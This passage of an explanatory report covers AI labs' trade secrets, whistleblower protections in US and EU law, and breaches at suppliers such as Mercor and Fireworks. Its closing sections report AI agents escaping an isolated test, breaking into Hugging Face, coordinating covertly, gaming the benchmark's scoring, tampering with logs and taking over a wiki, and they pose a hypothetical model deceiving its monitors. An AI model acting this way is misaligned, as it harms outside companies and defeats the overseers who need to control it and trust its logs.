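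For a method that halves the computation needed, s is 2. If the field's efficiency triples each year, which is close to the older estimate that RAND cites, t is ln 2 / ln 3 years, or about 7.6 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year, which shortens t to 4.6 months.

| What the secret saves | Field improves threefold a year | Field improves sixfold a year |
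|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the computation | 5 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Half | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| Nine-tenths | 25 months | 15 months |

The calculation assumes that progress is steady, that the rival keeps up with the field's average, and that other improvements can make up for the missing one. The field's average includes progress from methods that labs keep secret from each other, so a rival that relies on published research may take longer.

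The result measures how long rivals take to reach the efficiency the lab had when it started using the secret. This is not the length of the lab's lead, because the lab will also have improved in the meantime. If its secret still works alongside everyone's later improvements, the lab could remain twice as efficient as its rivals until they find the same method or an equally good substitute. But a published paper or a careless conversation could end the advantage the next day.

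A secret can be valuable even if it doesn't stay secret for long. A method that saves a tenth of the computation can be worthwhile on its first large training run, even if rivals reach the same efficiency five weeks later. A thief would gain most by stealing it just before a large training run of their own.

Courts are slow by comparison. xAI's case against OpenAI lasted almost nine months and never went beyond whether xAI had alleged enough. By then, at either rate of progress, rivals would have matched a secret that halved the cost of training. Damages could still compensate the owner, but a court order would have to come within the first few months to protect much of the advantage. Apple got its agreed order in just over three months, and xAI got its restraining order against Li in five days.

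## Disclosures by employees about safety

Some employees disclose a lab's confidential information because they think the lab is doing something dangerous. The lab can fairly call this a leak if it never authorised the recipient to have the information, whatever the employee's motives. But the leak may also be a protected disclosure under the law.

These disclosures are especially important in the United States, where labs have few duties to reveal dangers. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no broad US rule requires developers to tell the public when a model behaves alarmingly but hasn't yet caused concrete harm. If managers don't report such behaviour, outsiders may learn of it only from an employee.

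Legal protection depends mainly on what the employee disclosed, to whom, for what purpose, and how much more than that purpose required. Many safety complaints don't involve a leak. An engineer who tells her manager that a model is unsafe hasn't leaked anything, because the manager is allowed to know. If she tells a newspaper that the lab skipped a test, she may have broken her contract, but the fact probably isn't a trade secret, since knowing it wouldn't help a competitor much.

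### Federal immunity for confidential reports

The main federal protection is section 1833(b) of title 18, which Congress added in the DTSA. It gives individuals immunity under every federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (vLex, *18 U.S.C. § 1833 Exceptions to Prohibitions*, 2023). The immunity also covers disclosing a secret in a court filing made under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation can use the secret in that case, as long as any document containing it is under seal.

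Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants, or refer to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. A lab can still sue someone it failed to notify, but can't collect exemplary damages or attorney fees from them under the DTSA.

The immunity doesn't cover a report about something dangerous but legal, or any disclosure to a journalist. It applies to disclosing a secret, not to obtaining one. PolicyRisk notes in its summary of the section that an employee can't break into a system to get the material. Because the immunity covers only trade secret law, it doesn't by itself stop a lab from firing the employee or suing them for breach of contract.

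Employees can also face legal trouble for taking too much material. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents from its office and given them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because it wasn't yet clear what the documents contained or whether he planned to use them for anything else. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), which predates the immunity, the Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment for breach of contract against an employee who had copied nearly 11 gigabytes of files to support a fraud claim. The court objected that she had copied them indiscriminately. By that standard, an AI researcher could hardly justify copying a model's weights to prove that the lab had tested it badly.

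### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

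Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to equity, although Piper found his signature on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and within days it released most former employees from their promise not to disparage the company. That July, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements also contained non-disparagement terms, and said the people who signed them were free to speak.

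Labs don't need non-disparagement agreements to protect trade secrets, because confidentiality agreements already prohibit people from revealing them. A non-disparagement agreement prohibits criticism of the company, even if everything the critic says is already public.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these "focus on illegal activity" (quoted by the Institute for Law & AI), while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

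The letter asked labs to stop banning criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and let employees speak openly as long as they protected trade secrets. Its boldest request was that labs not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising concerns have failed. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one existed, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

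This compromise is reasonable in principle but would be hard to apply. An employee who got no answer for a month might conclude that the process had failed, while the lab might say it was still investigating.

The following month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required employees to give up their right to whistleblower payments and to seek the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

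### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The technology news site The Information reported that the company had accused him of leaking.

Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need as its models approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster and sent the document to three outside researchers for feedback. He described sharing documents this way as normal at OpenAI. He said that when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

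He also described an earlier memo in which he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or algorithmic secrets. After a security incident, he shared the memo with members of the board and received a formal warning. He said OpenAI later told him the memo was the reason it was firing him instead of giving him another warning.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised at the company hadn't led to his departure. She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including how he described its security. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published its own description of the document.

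If Aschenbrenner described the document accurately, it would have saved a rival very little work, so OpenAI would have struggled to show that it was a trade secret. Sharing it could still have broken the company's confidentiality rules. The federal immunity wouldn't have protected him, because he was asking outside researchers for comments, not reporting to officials or lawyers investigating a crime.

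Sharing the memo with the board was not a leak, because board members are entitled to know about the company's security. If OpenAI fired him partly for the memo, it punished an employee for warning about the theft of its secrets. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

### Who SB 53 protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some reports of dangers even when no law has been broken. According to the text on FindLaw, SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or to use a contract or policy to prevent them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has violated the law's rules on transparency and incident reporting, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

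The act protects disclosures only to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't cover disclosures to the press or the public, so a lab can still ask departing employees not to criticise it in a newspaper, as OpenAI once did, as long as they remain free to talk to the authorities.

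Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that employees can rarely calculate how much harm such a new risk would cause, and that a danger to 49 people apparently wouldn't be enough. New York's general whistleblower law has no such minimum.

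It also isn't clear who counts as a covered employee. In FindLaw's text of the definitions, the term means an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the term could cover anyone who works on information security, because the definition of an incident in this part of the act includes theft of weights that leads to loss of property. A court could also limit the term to a small safety team.

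If the broader reading is right, an employee could report some thefts that the lab has no duty to report because they haven't hurt anyone. For example, a security employee who reasonably believed the thieves could use the model to make a biological weapon could probably tell the attorney general immediately. She might even be able to warn about poor security before anyone stole the weights, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers how a lab stores its models.

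Employees outside this group rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. It protects reports of suspected violations, including violations of SB 53, to a government agency or a manager. It doesn't protect a report that something lawful is dangerous. It also makes an exception for employers who act against staff for breaching trade secret confidentiality, while SB 53's rule for covered employees has no such exception. A safety researcher who gives the attorney general a file of trade secrets may therefore have better protection from dismissal than a colleague outside the group who does the same.

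### Internal reports and penalties in California

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously within the company. The lab must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

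Employees need only good faith to use this channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this part of SB 53 if the lab punished them.

An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the protected disclosure was a contributing factor. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This rule helps employees because the lab usually holds most of the evidence about why it fired someone. A court can also order the lab to pay the attorney fees of an employee who wins. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a negligible amount for a large lab.

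SB 53 doesn't cover contractors, although labs often use them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection. The act also applies only to frontier developers, which it defines by a compute threshold. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, so an employee elsewhere might struggle to find out whether the act applied.

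### New York and the federal bills

The final version of New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection. Workers in the state can instead use section 740 of the New York Labor Law, which covers current and former employees and many independent contractors. It protects reports to a supervisor or public body about suspected violations or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the conduct causing the danger is legal. Workers must usually try to notify their employer before going to a public body.

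In September 2026, New York's attorney general asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Covered employees in California may not be protected if they use the portal to report a danger that breaks no law, because SB 53 refers to "the Attorney General", which presumably means California's.

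U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. The last category closely fits the security memo Aschenbrenner described. Employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and if the company retaliated, they could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

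Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that the bill covers former employees and independent contractors, and doesn't require them to prove that anyone broke the law. *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had backed it. But the bill went to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it and, according to Legisletter's record, had gone no further by June 2026.

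That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, combines whistleblower protections with a three-year restriction on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A law combining the two would need to make clear that employees kept their protections under state labour law.

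### Going public in Europe

European law gives employees more freedom to tell the public. Under Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, a court must reject a trade secret claim against someone who disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. The misconduct doesn't have to be illegal, and the article doesn't limit who may receive the information. It has a separate exception for freedom of expression, including media freedom.

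The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 adds protection against retaliation. It covers current and former employees, contractors, and relatives who could suffer retaliation through their own work. It applies to breaches of certain EU rules, including the AI Act since August 2026, and to acts that defeat the purpose of those rules without technically breaking them. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. To avoid liability for revealing trade secrets, they also need reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach.

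A whistleblower must normally report to the authorities, with or without reporting internally first, and give them three months to act, or six in justified cases, before going public. A whistleblower can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger, that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation. The directive does not cover a dangerous practice that has nothing to do with EU law.

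### Disputed dismissals since 2025

Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that he filed the case in California state court. He now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

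Kim alleges that xAI fired him after he repeatedly complained that it was neglecting safety in developing Grok. Сизов's *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (2026) reports that he feared the chatbot could encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. In his lawsuit, Kim argues that Grok confirmed his fears when it compared itself to Hitler. Neither company had commented when 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) covered the lawsuit on 11 June.

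SB 53 took effect after Kim left, so he presumably has to rely on older laws that protect reports of illegal conduct. That would explain why, according to 凤凰网科技, his complaint connects xAI's safety failures with possible violations of consumer protection law and rules on weapons and explosives. These accounts describe complaints he made while working at xAI, and none of them suggests that he gave trade secrets to anyone outside the company. If he did not, there was no leak, and the dispute is about how xAI treated a safety warning.

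OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but Sayidali and colleagues, who treat the case as part of a pattern, acknowledge that almost nobody can prove whether it was retaliation.

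### One set of training logs, three disclosures

Suppose a lab's training logs show a model deceiving the lab's monitoring system in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Managers decide not to report this to California, although SB 53 requires them to. The logs also contain valuable training settings. An engineer who is allowed to read the logs sends a copy in confidence to the state's attorney general.

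The federal immunity covers this kind of disclosure, so the lab can't successfully sue her under trade secret law. If she is a covered employee, SB 53 also protects her job. She should still remove any settings that investigators don't need, because sending them would help the lab argue that she had some other purpose. Copying the logs of every training run would be much harder to defend.

If the model's behaviour was dangerous but the lab broke no law, the federal immunity does not apply, because there is no suspected violation to report. SB 53 still protects a covered employee from retaliation if the danger is catastrophic, and a lawsuit over the report would probably count as retaliation. Employees who are not covered have neither protection.

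Suppose she sends the same logs to a reporter. In California, she loses the federal immunity and SB 53's protection, even if the lab broke the law and the reporter publishes only the evidence. The lab could fire her and sue for misappropriation, but it might have trouble identifying her. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court refused to let Apple force online journalists to reveal who had given them details of an unreleased product. Federal prosecutors would also struggle to prove the intent needed for a theft conviction if she only wanted to warn the public.

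An engineer in Paris might be able to send similar logs to a newspaper legally. The Whistleblower Directive would probably protect her if the logs showed that the lab had hidden a serious incident from the EU's AI Office, and the office did nothing for three months after she reported it. She would still need reasonable grounds for thinking it necessary to disclose the logs themselves, and those would be hard to establish if a description would have revealed the breach just as well.

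In the third example, an employee writes on a public blog that the lab lets its newest model run code overnight with nobody watching. She gives no technical details, and no law forbids the practice. The lab probably can't claim the practice as a trade secret, because knowing about it would save a rival almost no work. But the lab could accuse her of breaking her confidentiality agreement, and neither SB 53 nor New York's section 740 would protect her public post. In the EU, a court might consider the practice misconduct under the Trade Secrets Directive, but that would defeat only a trade secret claim.

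If the lab were a large frontier developer and had promised in its published safety framework to monitor the model at all times, it would be violating SB 53. She could then safely report the practice to the authorities, but she still couldn't rely on the act to protect her blog post.

### What labs and employees fear

Labs worry that employees will use safety as an excuse to release secrets. This is reasonable, because evidence that a model is dangerous is often in the same files as the methods that made it capable. An employee with a grudge could copy everything and later call it whistleblowing. Hackers could also steal the material from officials. But the American laws mainly protect confidential reports to officials, lawyers and managers, who won't use a training recipe to build a competing model. In the best-known disputes so far, nobody seems to have published a lab's weights or training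 recipe in the name of safety.

Employees worry that labs will use trade secrecy to hide dangers. Labs can define their secrets very broadly, as xAI did when it sued Li. If a confidentiality agreement is equally broad, employees can't easily tell what they are allowed to report. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report in which the US Government Accountability Office found that sweeping confidentiality agreements deter reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

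One recommendation is to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17, under which the SEC punishes companies for imposing agreements that impede reports to it, even if the agreements silenced nobody. A case in the 2024 fiscal year led to an $18 million penalty. The rule seems a good model for AI because a lab could comply by narrowing its contracts, without giving up any trade secrets.

Sayidali and colleagues also want Congress to explicitly ban companies from taking back equity in retaliation, which would directly address the threat Kokotajlo faced. Their proposal to protect unpaid outside testers is harder to put into practice, because it should stop a lab from cutting off a tester for finding an embarrassing fault while still letting it cut off someone who is using a test account to distil the model.

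Better protection won't achieve much if the officials who receive a report can't act on it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a lab hasn't broken the law. An engineer could report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law through the right channel, keep her job, and see nothing change. She might then go to a newspaper, and she would have much less protection for doing so.

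## Breaches at suppliers, hosts and partners

Labs have to trust outsiders as well as employees with their secrets. They buy training data and rent computers from other companies, ask outsiders to test unreleased models, and give some customers early access. A third-party breach is a breach at one of these outside firms. The lab can lose a secret this way even if no intruder touches its own systems, and it may not find out until somebody tells it.

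### Who holds a lab's material

| Holder | What it may hold | Whose secret it is | Who is likely to notice a loss first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Commissioned answers, grading rubrics, instructions to workers | Usually the lab's, though the vendor's software is its own | The vendor, unless the hackers announce it |
| Cloud or model host | Weights, training code, datasets | Whichever customer stored it | The host |
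| Evaluator | Access to unreleased models, internal logs, test results | The lab's, though the test questions may be the evaluator's | The lab or the evaluator, depending on who keeps the access records |
| Early customer | Access to a model, sometimes the weights | The lab's | Often nobody until the material appears in public, as Mistral's Miqu model did |

The contract normally settles who owns what. US law also treats a company licensed to use a trade secret as an owner, so a lab and its vendor may both be able to sue over the same stolen dataset.

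A lab's contract with a supplier, host or partner usually decides who has to tell whom about a breach. The AI incident laws place duties on the company that develops or provides the model. If a cloud company lost a lab's weights, California's SB 53 wouldn't require the cloud company to tell anyone, and the lab could only report what it had learned. A careful lab therefore writes into every contract a deadline for notifying it of a breach.

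A lab can reduce the problem by letting outsiders work on its premises instead of sending them files. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated an incident there. They spent six days on site, and OpenAI could redact their report, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A data vendor can't easily work this way, because it has to show the lab's instructions to the people who write the data.

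### Secrets shared in confidence

Sharing a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement doesn't end its legal protection, because the agreement obliges the recipient to keep the secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that owners lose their rights by disclosing a secret to people who have no such obligation.

The owner has to follow the agreement, though. Convolve, a small technology company, had agreed with two larger ones to confirm in writing, within 20 days, that anything it told them orally was confidential. It didn't do this for some disclosures, and in *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013) a federal appeals court held that those disclosures had lost trade secret protection. A lab could make the same mistake if its researchers explain over a video call what a good answer looks like and nobody sends the required written confirmation.

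The duty of confidentiality also has to cover everyone who sees the secret. A vendor may pass a lab's rubric to thousands of freelancers, and each of them should have signed a confidentiality agreement. Courts sometimes infer such agreements from the circumstances, but a lab would be unwise to rely on that.

If a hacker steals a lab's rubric from a vendor, the lab still has a trade secret, because the theft alone doesn't make the rubric generally known. The lab can sue anyone who knowingly buys the stolen copy. But if the hacker posts the rubric publicly, the lab may lose its protection even though it did nothing wrong.

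### The Mercor breach

Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI labs. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In late March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many developers use to connect their programs to AI models. The code collected login credentials from companies that installed it.

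On 2 April, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. Mercor said it had moved quickly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were investigating. It confirmed very little about what the hackers had taken.

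Most of the other details came from the attackers. Lapsus$, a gang that extorts companies by threatening to release their data, claimed to have up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's questions about the claims.

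The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks down the four terabytes, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims. It lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These add up to about 4.15 terabytes, consistent with the gang's total, but this is weak confirmation because the hackers may have supplied all the numbers. The Next Web also says that Mercor itself found that about four terabytes had been exposed, whereas Nolan attributes the figure only to Lapsus$.

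If the breakdown is right, almost three-quarters of the material was video and identity documents. The breakdown has no separate category for the labs' datasets or instructions, although the source code, database or messages could contain some. The amount of data taken is a poor measure of the labs' losses, since a thousand grading rubrics might take up only a few megabytes.

The Next Web, citing Wired, reports that the breach may have revealed how several labs select and label data and plan their training. Nolan describes similar reports as unconfirmed. The public evidence shows that the labs' methods may have been exposed, but not that they leaked.

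Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and said nothing in public. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects going. Anthropic hadn't commented publicly by 4 April, though The Next Web reports that it was investigating too. The responses from Meta and OpenAI don't show whether their methods leaked. A sensible customer would stop sending material to a supplier even before knowing what the supplier had lost, and OpenAI may have continued simply because it needed the data.

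The Next Web also reports that Lapsus$ began auctioning the stolen data. A sale to one buyer could do a lab more commercial harm than publication, because that buyer might be the only rival to benefit. But the lab would be in a stronger legal position, because the material would still be secret from everyone else.

### Workers' data and labs' methods

Mercor's legal duty to notify people almost certainly came from its contractors' personal data, not from anything it held for the labs. The exposed information may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 current and former contractors and customers.

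California's data breach law requires a business to notify residents of the state when an unauthorised person acquires certain unencrypted personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security number. Since January 2026, the business has had to do this within 30 days of discovering the breach. If it has to notify more than 500 residents, it must also send a copy of the notice to the state's attorney general. A company that holds personal data owned by another business must tell that business about a breach immediately. The law doesn't cover grading rubrics or training plans, because they aren't personal information.

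The AI laws don't fill the gap, because SB 53 doesn't cover stolen methods and a vendor's instruction documents fit the European rules poorly.

The US securities rule on material cybersecurity incidents covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so it could apply to information that Meta keeps with a supplier. But Meta had forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, so it could easily have decided that the loss of some training instructions wasn't material to its investors.

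The lawsuits follow the same pattern. One contractor sued on 1 April, before most details were public. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, counts at least seven class actions. They concern workers' information, including biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and some complaints are about how Mercor collected the data.

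Mercor probably told the labs anyway, because it needed their business and presumably owed them notice under its contracts. But a vendor that lost all its rubrics and no personal data would be legally required to tell only the customers named in its contracts. The public would then know less about the breach, even though it was a more serious loss of AI secrets.

A supplier's breach can also make headlines about a lab without involving trade secrets. In November 2025 hackers took names, email addresses, approximate technical details and user IDs belonging to thousands of OpenAI users from Mixpanel, a company that analyses how people use websites. A user sued both companies within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025). The users had good reason to complain, but a rival couldn't have used the data to build anything.

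### Fireworks AI and its customers

Fireworks AI customises and runs models for more than 10,000 customers, so it holds material that belongs to many other companies. Hackers got into its systems twice in October 2026.

Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a criminal group took account and billing information as well as "secrets". In computer security, a secret is a password, key or other credential, not a trade secret. But *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Incomplete models could mean partly trained weights, or adapters for models that anyone can download. The adapters would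 be more useful to a thief.

In the second breach, criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. On 24 October they reached those machines and ran their own work on them. They also gained access to internal data, invoices, datasets and other AI-related material. A person familiar with the matter said the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

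Fireworks believes its breaches belong to a wider series of attacks in which criminals hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it. According to Greig, Google's security researchers have seen fraudulent charges from such attacks exceed $100,000 in a day. Some of the intruders may therefore have wanted the computing power more than the data, but any dataset they took has still leaked.

Notion, which makes software for organising work, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify how its customers were using AI. Fireworks notified it of a breach on 2 November. Notion disconnected its systems and deleted its data from Fireworks, but Fireworks did not say until 6 November that the intruders may have accessed potential customer data. Fireworks published a fuller account three days later. The 2 November notice came nine days after the intruders reached Fireworks' machines if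 it concerned the second breach, or almost four weeks after if it concerned the first.

In the second breach, the news had to pass from the cloud company to Fireworks, then to Notion, and then to Notion's customers. Each company in such a chain has to work out what it lost before it can tell the next one, and has a commercial reason to be sure before it says anything alarming. A lab that stores material with a supplier should therefore also ask which suppliers that company uses.

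Fireworks named Notion and the coding company Cursor among the customers it was helping. Neither is a frontier lab, so although the Fireworks breaches show that model hosts are a security risk, they are not a known leak from a frontier lab.

### Access to Claude Mythos through a vendor

The intruders at Mercor and Fireworks took files. In 2026, unauthorised users were able to use Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model through a vendor's environment, but nobody has reported that they copied its weights.

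As with stolen credentials, the owner can cut off access and usually check what people asked. But Anthropic would struggle to find out what Lapsus$ or its customers read in Mercor's database.

The incident also fits the reporting rules badly. Both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice concern access to the weights. Someone who queries a model uses its weights but doesn't obtain them, so neither theft rule clearly applies. But Anthropic restricted Mythos to control who could use it, so use by the wrong people was a failure even if no files were taken. The event should be recorded as unauthorised use, separately from leaks of weights.

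### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which stores models and datasets for other organisations, some of them privately. The agents were looking for answers to a test that OpenAI was running on the hacking abilities of several models. The test environment was meant to be isolated, but the agents got out. OpenAI mainly blames an internal research model that it never released, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

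Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models. Later accounts describe a wider intrusion. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the agents behind it ran code on 41 production servers. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that they also reached an internal database, a few source code repositories and five customer datasets. According to the security company Elastic, the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to two hacking benchmarks in those datasets.

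OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset on Hugging Face. The data belonged to whoever had stored it on Hugging Face, not to OpenAI.

The agents also compromised OpenAI, gaining full administrator access to a research cluster and reaching hundreds of stored credentials. OpenAI said that this didn't affect its customers' data or its products. The breach was serious, and a spy with the same access might have been able to take a lot. But the agents were already running inside OpenAI, so the breach would count as a leak of the company's secrets only if they had passed something to an outsider.

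### What METR found

The METR and Redwood investigators focused on 7 to 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

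The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it responded. Their report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but not about whether the company should have stopped them. International Business Times reports that an OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, and that staff who handled a security alert on 27 June decided the testing didn't need to stop. OpenAI has accepted that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

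Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI understood what had happened. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI asked that day whether it was affected, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found while investigating its own systems. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

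### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion. OpenAI's position under the AI laws was less clear.

A deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar but more tentative view in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The intrusion didn't seem to have caused enough harm for most of SB 53's categories, leaving only the category for models that deceive their developers. They thought the hardest part of that category to meet would be its requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, with the same definition.

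Both opinions came before the METR findings of late August. If agents tried to falsify logs, the argument that they deceived OpenAI is much stronger than it looked in July. It is also awkward to argue that the risk hadn't materially increased when OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. The state's reading is still defensible, because stealing test answers is far less serious than causing a catastrophe. But it shows that the law requires a company to report very little when its models break into another company.

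The wording of the EU's Code of Practice better suits a case where a model breaks into another company. A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly on 21 July, the day after it made the connection, so its notice to the Commission would have been well within the Code's five-day deadline. But the official described bilateral contact, which may not have been a formal report under Article 55 of the AI Act.

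OpenAI could argue that it owed no formal report because the main model was never on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out this gap in the Act. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if it was already on sale in Europe.

OpenAI did file a report about a different incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki and left about 18,000 posts there. The European Commission confirmed that it received the report but wouldn't say when. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, so a duty to report promptly would have achieved little until somebody told OpenAI about it.

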